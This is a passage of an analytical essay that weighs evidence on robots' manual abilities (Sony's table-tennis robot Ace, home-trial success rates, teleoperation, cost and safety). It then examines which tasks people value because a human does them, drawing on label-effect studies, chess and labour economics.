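2. People demonstrate tasks, usually by operating the robot remotely, while software records the images and the position of every joint. One short activity of 10 to 30 seconds may need hundreds of demonstrations.
3. Through imitation learning, the model comes to produce movements like the demonstrator's when it gets similar images and the same instruction.
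4. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, on the real robot or in simulation.
5. At work, the robot takes new images, runs the model again and updates its movements, over and over.

Each source of training data has a different weakness.

| Source | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated robots | Exact joint positions matched with video | Operators work slowly and feel little of what the robot touches |
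| Videos of people | About 35,000 years of footage on YouTube alone | Forces, and accurate finger positions in three dimensions |
| Simulation | Fast, safe practice with automatic scoring | Accurate friction, and the way soft things bend |
| Robots already at work | Real objects and real consequences | Tasks that robots can't yet do well enough for anyone to use them |

Simulation works much better for walking than for handling things. According to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026), Apple trained a system called HALO on about 300 hours of simulated movement in 1,000 computer-generated homes. Apple then used it to control a real humanoid robot, a Unitree G1, in rooms that were new to it. The robot succeeded in 91% of 360 trials. It walked to a named object, sat on chairs, squeezed sideways through half-open doors, crawled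 under tables and pushed boxes. Almost none of this needs fingers. In manipulation, by contrast, Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

He prefers the last source in the table. Companies would combine learning with conventional engineering to get robots into narrow jobs, collect data while the robots work, and then move on to similar tasks. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year collection, but all of it comes from sorting packages.

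### Sony's table-tennis robot

Ace, a robot arm with eight joints, is the best evidence that a machine can outperform skilled people at a fast physical task. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball, and three other devices measure its spin. Sony's engineers used reinforcement learning in simulation to train Ace to rally.

In April 2025, Sony's table tennis robot Ace played five elite players and two professionals. The elite players had each competed for more than ten years and trained for about 20 hours a week. Ace won three of its five matches against them and lost both matches against the professionals, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), a press release for the scientific paper that appeared a year after the matches. Ace won seven of 13 games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table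 Tennis Pros*.

The robot has improved since. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played eight professionals between February and April 2026 and beat seven of them at least once. Four of the eight played in internal matches without outside umpires. The other four were two women and two men. Ace won every match against the women, Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings, and Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals. It won half its matches against one of the men and a third against the other. Hirano thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only about 50th among men, because men with stronger serves and more power could break through its defence.

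All eight players were facing Ace for the first time, and Hirano found it hard to play an opponent with no visible emotions. Players who faced it every month might find weaknesses. Ace would improve too, since Sony adds shots from its matches to the training data.

Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, called the result "much bigger than table tennis" in the company's announcement (Sony AI, 2026). He is right that machines can now react quickly enough and move precisely enough for work of this kind. But table tennis suits reinforcement learning unusually well. The ball and table are always the same, the rules settle every point within seconds, and engineers can simulate the ball's flight and bounce accurately, with corrections learned from real play. Handling a heap of wet towels offers none of these advantages.

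Other athletic results also need careful interpretation. A humanoid finished the Beijing half-marathon in 2026 faster than the human record, but the race didn't require it to handle objects. At that summer's World Humanoid Robot Games, the table-tennis robots had no cameras of their own and relied on ten around the table, as Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports. Humanoids also dance with surprising precision, but often in a fixed sequence practised under controlled conditions, which is much easier than dancing with a partner who stumbles.

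### Making coffee in a stranger's house

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, the coffee and a mug, work out how the coffee maker opens, and remove any used filter left inside. Most adults could do this, including those who don't drink coffee.

The closest published results cover parts of the test. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, describe a wheeled household robot that fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served it in under eight minutes. The robot did this in a model apartment for a report in Chinese state media, which is much weaker evidence than an independent test in an unfamiliar house.

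In September 2026, the American company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes around San Francisco, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The robots had practised these tasks elsewhere but had no training in the homes. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in what 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) describes as a blind evaluation. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* adds that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, and that an otherwise similar model completed 9% without first learning from Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Figure ran the test itself, though a company would be unlikely to invent a 44% failure rate. If the outcomes were independent, a robot with this success rate would finish three chores in a row about 18% of the time.

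Robots' abilities are uneven in laboratory tests. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model succeeded in 92.5% of trials on short one-armed tasks of a kind it had trained on, and in 72% of trials that required two arms. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested a widely used model called π0.5. It took meat off a grill every time but never fitted a ring onto a square peg, though it had trained on both tasks, and it averaged about 24% on tasks it hadn't trained on. One model in *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) folded a towel in all five attempts but stacked a block in only two. Five attempts are too few to measure reliability well, because a robot that succeeds 55% of the time will still succeed in all five about once in every 20 sets.

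Many robot demonstrations feature towels because folding them suits current methods. The roboticist Benjie Holson writes in IEEE Spectrum that basic laundry folding needs little force and only an open-and-shut grip, and that errors of a centimetre or more do no harm. In September 2025 he set 15 harder chores, such as unlocking a door with a key and hanging up a dress shirt, and expected them to take years. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. That was surprising, but it doesn't show that a robot can complete these chores nine times out of ten in other people's houses.

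General-purpose language models are weaker at handling objects. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine of them write code to control a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine steered it through a warehouse without moving any packages. None got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put a total of five dishes in the rack. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish after the testers told them it was fragile.

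### Remote operators, speed and interruptions

Some robots that appear to do housework have a person controlling them, so their performance is not evidence that a machine can do the work by itself. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried 1X's home robot NEO in 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). For anything complicated, an employee in a virtual-reality headset would have to operate it. 1X now says that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can book remote help with harder jobs.

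Robots are also often slow. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright, a task that takes a person a few seconds. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all ten and took 4 minutes.

Factories are easier for robots because companies can arrange the work around them. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's humanoid robots placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's wireless network for the robots. About five million industrial robots of all kinds were operating worldwide in 2025, and most had nothing close to general manual skill.

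One of the most useful figures for an employer is how long a robot works before somebody has to step in. By Goldberg's rough estimate, Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person helps out. His totals imply that each machine sorts about 500 packages an hour, so one that drops three handles more than 99% correctly. One worker can look after many such machines in a warehouse. Needing help that often would make a household robot a nuisance, and even three drops a year would be unacceptable for a robot that lifts patients.

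### Whether better AI will soon solve robotics

Elon Musk of Tesla, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others expect humanoids to perform surgery or serve as butlers within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Their main reason is that the methods behind language models seem to work for robots too. Figure found that its robots improved predictably as it added recordings of human behaviour, much as language models improve with more text. Anthropic says that current general-purpose models can't control a humanoid without a separately trained movement system, but scores on its own robot tests rose from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview.

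Capable AI could also speed up the engineering. The bottle experiment got four times faster because Astra gained new control tools, developed with OpenAI's coding system, without a newly trained model or a new arm. An AI that excelled at research might write better simulators, design better hands and find ways to learn from far less data. If so, the order that Erdil predicts would still hold, but AI might automate plumbing soon after research.

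Brooks thinks humanoids that can do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, are at least decades away. He cites both the missing data on touch and the limits of robot hands. Nobody has made hands with jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial use, so most robots still have two parallel jaws or a suction cup. Hands also wear out, and running a program faster won't show engineers how a finger fails after a year of work.

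Making robots safe may take just as long. Edwards (2025), in *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*, quotes Brooks's advice to stay at least three metres from any full-size walking robot. A robot twice as tall as another, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the floor or a person with 16 times the energy. A robot that replaced a nurse would have to work much closer than three metres to frail people all day.

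Cost matters too, at least for definitions that require machines to be cheaper than people. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a San Francisco pilot program that charges $30 an hour for robots that cost $50,000 each to make. Each robot would need nearly 1,700 paid hours to cover that cost, not counting repairs, electricity or any human help.

People on both sides have a commercial interest. Musk's company makes humanoids, while Brooks's makes wheeled warehouse robots and Goldberg's makes sorting machines. Brooks's essay is more than a year old, and the hardware has changed since. According to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*, Figure's latest robot has touch sensors in its fingers and cameras in its palms, though this is still far from the 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand.

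The evidence favours the optimists on walking, carrying and handling soft objects, where robots have improved faster than Holson, for one, expected. But it favours Brooks on work that depends on fine touch or happens close to people. An independent review by Epoch AI found the same divide in commercial use. Robots were already delivering food and moving goods around warehouses, but they were not yet used commercially for most industrial and household tasks. I expect plumbing to be one of the last jobs that machines take over, because a plumber may have to work by feel on a corroded joint he can't see.

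## Tasks in which being human is part of what people want

Some tasks are intrinsically human, meaning that their value depends on a human doing them. In racing, for example, spectators still watch people run, even though a humanoid robot has covered a half-marathon faster than any person has, and motorcycles could do so a century ago. Plumbing is not intrinsically human, because people don't mind who fixes a leaking joint as long as it stops leaking, so a robot that could do it would replace the plumber.

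One can find such tasks by imagining a machine that produces exactly the same result as a person and asking whether people would accept it instead. People say no for several reasons, some of which look much more permanent than others.

| Why people want a person | Examples | Would a machine with the same output do? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule requires one | Juror, doctor who signs a certificate | Yes, if the rule changed |
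| Somebody has to answer for the result | Judge, surgeon | Partly, since its owner could pay damages |
| Shared history | Parent, old friend | No, and neither would another person |
| People admire human effort | Athlete, chess player | No |
| The work reports the maker's own life | Memoirist | No, because the report would be false |

### Rules, responsibility and shared history

Rules about who may do a job often change. English law kept women off ordinary juries until 1919. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot scheme in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. If a machine can't do a task only because the law requires a human signature, the task isn't intrinsically human. But some people would object to a machine juror even if its verdicts were always right, because they think only someone who could stand trial should judge a defendant. Changing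 the law would not remove their objection.

Part of being responsible for a mistake is paying for it, and a company can do that for a machine's mistakes as it does for a faulty brake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a bereaved passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But a surgeon who operates while drunk can also lose her licence and go to prison, and a current AI system has nothing comparable to lose. An employer could keep one person legally responsible for the work of many machines, but that would save only one job, and it is hard to see how she could fairly be blamed for thousands of decisions she had no time to check.

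A parent or an old friend is irreplaceable for a different reason. They are a particular individual who shares a history with you. If your oldest friend dies, another person with the same kindness and the same jokes is not a substitute, because that person didn't know you at nineteen. Being human is therefore not enough to replace them, and it may not even be necessary. A machine that had lived with a family for thirty years would share a history with them, whatever else it lacked.

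Memoirs differ from the other cases because the author's identity affects whether the words are true. A former prisoner can truthfully write that she spent six years in a cell, but the same sentence would be false if a machine wrote it about itself. *The Education of Little Tree* lost its place on the non-fiction list because its author, though human, had not lived the life it described.

### A song that turns out to be generated

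Suppose a song about a father's death makes you cry, and you later learn that software generated it. If the song then means less to you, even though the recording is the same, part of what you valued was something other than the sound.

You might resent the deception, which a clear label would have prevented. Or you might have wanted sincerity and assumed that the songwriter had lost a father. In that case you would also be disappointed to learn that a professional with two living parents had written the song to meet a deadline. If you would still rather the song came from that professional than from software, you value human authorship for its own sake.

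The songwriter Nick Cave argues that it always matters whether a song was written by a human. In a 2019 letter reprinted in The Marginalian, he accepts that AI might produce a song as good as Nirvana's "Smells Like Teen Spirit", and might make people feel more excited and rebellious than any human songwriter could. But he thinks a great song also inspires awe, which comes from hearing "human limitation and the audacity to transcend it". His examples include Beethoven composing the Ninth Symphony while almost totally deaf. Cave concludes that a machine could write "a good song, but not a great one", because it has unlimited potential and therefore nothing to overcome.

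People also cite Beethoven's deafness to argue that a machine could compose without hearing or feeling anything. That argument is about what a composer needs to write the notes, so it is compatible with the point about what listeners admire once they know how he wrote them.

Cave's argument has two weaknesses. First, AI systems do have limits, and most still can't write a good novel, but they show no sign of struggling with those limits. Second, listeners can't admire a struggle they don't know about, unless they can somehow hear it in the music. Staff at the Eastman School mistook a program's mazurka for real Chopin, which suggests that listeners can't reliably hear it.

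His view developed in later letters on the site where he answers fans' questions. Cave (2023), in *Issue #218 / January 2023*, responded to a lyric ChatGPT had written in his style by saying that songs arise out of suffering and that "data doesn't suffer". He wrote that even a song nobody could tell from an original would be a replication. Cave (2026), in *Issue #359 / April 2026*, expects generated songs to become indistinguishable from human ones, "perhaps even superior", but "entirely devoid of soul". He had earlier predicted that the machine's songs would be worse, but by then he was saying that they would lack something even if they were better.

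In *The Hidden Cost of AI Art*, the fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson (2026) accepts that language models may someday write better books than he does. He found "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated song that had topped a Billboard country chart, catchy and admits that he couldn't have told it from a human one. His objection is that making art changes the person who makes it. He wrote five unpublished novels before *Elantris*, the first of them "truly awful", and writing them made him someone who could write a good one. On this view, a finished book is partly evidence of that work, and an AI "cannot be changed by that creation".

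This last claim is usually true of a released model, though a model still in reinforcement learning does change in response to its own attempts. Sanderson's main point holds in both cases, because a machine can't grow on your behalf. That is a good reason to keep writing, but it gives readers much less reason to choose a human novel, since they don't usually buy books to help the author grow.

Sanderson also says he would applaud Data, the android in *Star Trek*, for painting and writing poetry, because Data wanted to grow. So he doesn't require the artist to be human. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who discusses the speech, sees art as a way for an artist to communicate a complex state of mind to an audience. A machine with a mind might be able to do that too. Both writers seem to use "human" to mean something like "a being with an inner life", and humans are the only artists they are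 confident have one.

### What happens when only the label changes

Cave's view implies that the same work should affect people less when they think a machine made it. Researchers test this by showing everyone the same material and changing only what each person is told about its source. The resulting difference in people's judgements is called the label effect.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the basic design, people described a recent emotional experience and then read a reply. AI wrote every reply, but some participants thought another person had written theirs. Those participants rated the replies as more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, than the other participants did. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*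 (Zhao, 2025), a student project, puts the effect in the first study at 0.34 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person who believed in a human author would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the belief made no difference.

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, labelling a reply as AI or human made almost no difference when the AI focused on showing that it understood the person's feelings, but the label mattered when the AI claimed to share those feelings or to care. People evidently believe that a machine can understand them but doubt that it can feel sorry for them. When participants could choose between an immediate AI reply and a delayed human one, many waited. Some waited just to have a person read what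 they had written, even when they would get no reply.

In visual art, *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* found that people who thought they were looking at human work rated it 5.12 on average, and people who thought it came from AI rated the same work 4.47. The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, calculated from the published means and spreads. (The article itself prints 0.22, which doesn't fit its other figures.)

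The label doesn't always matter this much in music. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, describes an experiment in which listeners liked classical excerpts less if they thought AI had composed them, but did not consistently do the same with electronic music. Perhaps people already expect a machine to be involved in that genre. With poems, the label can reverse readers' preferences. Mounk's *The Third Humbling of Humanity* reports that in Porter and Machery's experiment, readers preferred the AI poems when they didn't know who had written them, and the human poems when they did.

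A better reply can partly make up for being labeled as AI. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* varied both the real and the stated author of replies to medical questions. Readers rated replies as more empathetic if a chatbot had written them and, independently, if they thought a doctor had. The highest ratings therefore went to chatbot replies attributed to doctors. This gives anyone who sells advice or consolation a motive to use AI and hide it. Hiding it could also damage trust in real people, since Rubin and colleagues found that participants thought less of a supposedly human reply if they suspected AI had helped write it.

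*Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* points out that information about an artist's intentions and skill also changes how people judge human art, so prejudice against machines alone can't explain these preferences. In 1937 a leading expert hailed *The Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer. The painting lost most of its standing after Han van Meegeren confessed in 1945 to having painted it, although the work itself had not changed.

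People care partly about effort, but they are not very good at detecting it. In four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between replies truthfully labelled as human or AI. Most preferred human replies, although in the first study a quarter of them picked the AI most of the time. Yet they thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. They seem to have inferred effort from how thorough the text was, even though they knew a machine had produced it in seconds.

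### Familiarity and money

If the label effect comes from unfamiliarity, it should shrink as people get used to AI, but there is little evidence either way. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that attitudes to empathetic AI can improve with time, but they draw on single sessions, such as a 25-minute conversation that helped people whether or not they thought they were talking to a machine. Zhao repeated Rubin and colleagues' first study in late 2025 with a newer model and 272 usable participants, and found an effect of 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original. The sampling error is roughly 0.24 either way, so the effect could have grown, stayed the same or shrunk slightly. Zhao's participants were also older on average. Testing whether the effect fades with familiarity would require following the same people for years.

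Mounk thinks the preference for human work may be permanent, because people read partly to be close to another mind. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* criticises Perry for assuming that people can value only human empathy, and argues that attitudes can change. It compares attitudes to AI with attitudes to animals, whose mental lives people often underrate by their own standards. It adds that a recipient's attitude can't settle what empathy is worth, since a parent's care for a small child has value whether or not the child recognises it as care.

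People give up nothing when they rate a work, so ratings may exaggerate what they would give up for human work. In 2025 the economist Martin Abel and the writer Reed Johnson reported an experiment in which over 650 Americans read the first half of a story by ChatGPT. Half of them thought the novelist Jason Brown had written it. Those who knew it was by ChatGPT rated it as more predictable and less authentic, but they gave up just as much of their payment, and spent as much time on a dull typing task, to read the ending. Afterwards almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI. People who choose to wait for a human reply do give up time for it, so the preference for humans sometimes affects what people do. It may be stronger for comfort than for entertainment.

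### Chess after the engines

Chess is the longest-running test of what happens when machines overtake people at something people enjoy watching. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and another program beat his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 in 2006. Free software on a phone can now beat any grandmaster.

Human chess has remained popular even though engines play much better. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, and the two players in the 2024 world championship match shared a prize fund of $2.5 million. Engines also play tournaments against one another, but far fewer people watch them. Players who secretly copy an engine's moves face bans, although copying improves the quality of play. Spectators evidently want to see what a person can do under pressure. Engines may even have made human games more exciting, because a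 beginner can see from the computer's evaluation that the champion has just blundered.

Part of the growth had other causes, including the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Even so, chess shows that human performance can keep its value for decades after machines surpass it. But it isn't evidence that many people can earn a living that way, because a few dozen players attract most of the attention and are enough for an audience of millions.

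The example also doesn't apply to work that nobody watches. A company wants its accounts to be correct and on time, and the accountant's struggle adds nothing to their value. Film music is a less obvious case, because people do love some film composers. But a producer chooses the composer, usually on a budget, and the audience hears most of the score while paying attention to something else.

In the 1920s, American cinemas employed thousands of musicians to accompany silent films. When films with recorded sound arrived, the musicians' union campaigned against "canned music", and some audiences probably did prefer a live orchestra. Nearly all of those jobs still disappeared within a few years, but people kept paying to see musicians play at concerts, where they came for the performance itself.

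### How much human work people would buy

The marketing researchers Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer found a similar division in shopping. They report in *The Handmade Effect* (2015) that people paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to express love than when they only wanted the product that worked best.

People who prefer human work will not necessarily buy it. Suppose a reader would pay £10 for an AI novel and £13 for an equally good human one. If the human novel costs £12 and the AI novel costs 50p, she gains £1 by buying the human novel and £9.50 by buying the AI novel, so she buys the AI novel despite her preference. A price difference that large could easily outweigh a preference as modest as most of those in the label experiments.

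In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), the economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs consider a future in which machines drive down the value of most labour. They allow that people may want some work kept human, but they do not rely on this to support general wages. They argue that a society that wanted to maximise welfare would phase work out gradually, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. Others could go on working because they enjoy it, as Sanderson presumably would. If work also brings benefits that workers don't take into account, such as social ties, Korinek and Juelfs say society should encourage work until it finds another way to provide those benefits.

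In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. He calls the work that growth depends on bottleneck work, and the rest supplementary work. In his model, as computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

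Restrepo's conclusion about wages holds only if machines' work can substitute for people's. If a buyer wants a human singer, more computing power can't supply one. If people always spent 5% of their income on human performance, care and craft, labour's share of income could never fall below about 5%. In an economy twenty times the size of today's, that 5% would equal today's entire output. But nobody knows what the share would be, or whether it would last once people had grown up with machine singers.

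### Whether these tasks refute the claim

If intrinsically human tasks count, such as winning a women's marathon or being your oldest friend, then the claim that machines will surpass people at everything was false from the start, and no improvement in machines could have changed that. By the same reasoning, no person could surpass another at everything, because nobody can beat your sister at being your sister, even if she treats you badly. *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives a similar example. You will always be the best at working out what you in particular would do, since whatever you do is the right answer.

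The alternative is to exclude these tasks, because they depend on who does them and the claim is only about how well a task is done. The surveys of AI researchers used this reading, with instructions to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human. This view also has drawbacks. "Everything" then covers only what people can judge by its results, which leaves out much of what they care about most. And even if machines do something better, it doesn't follow that people will stop doing it or paying for it, as chess shows.

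Both sides could abuse the distinction. An enthusiast might excuse a machine's dull stories by saying readers are biased towards human authors. A sceptic who said no machine could write a moving song might be moved by one and then decide that only human songs count. Blind comparisons help prevent this. If judges prefer the human work without knowing its source, the machine has fallen short in ability, but if they prefer it only when the work is labelled, they care about who made it. Many tasks involve both. A bereaved client, for example, may want good advice and also want to talk to someone who has grieved.

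The second reading fits the claim better, because surpassing someone at a task means doing it better, and a machine that isn't eligible for the task hasn't done it worse. But completely replacing a father would include taking over everything he does for his daughter, and some of that has value because he is her father. A machine could not take over that part, even if it gave her better advice and never lost its temper.
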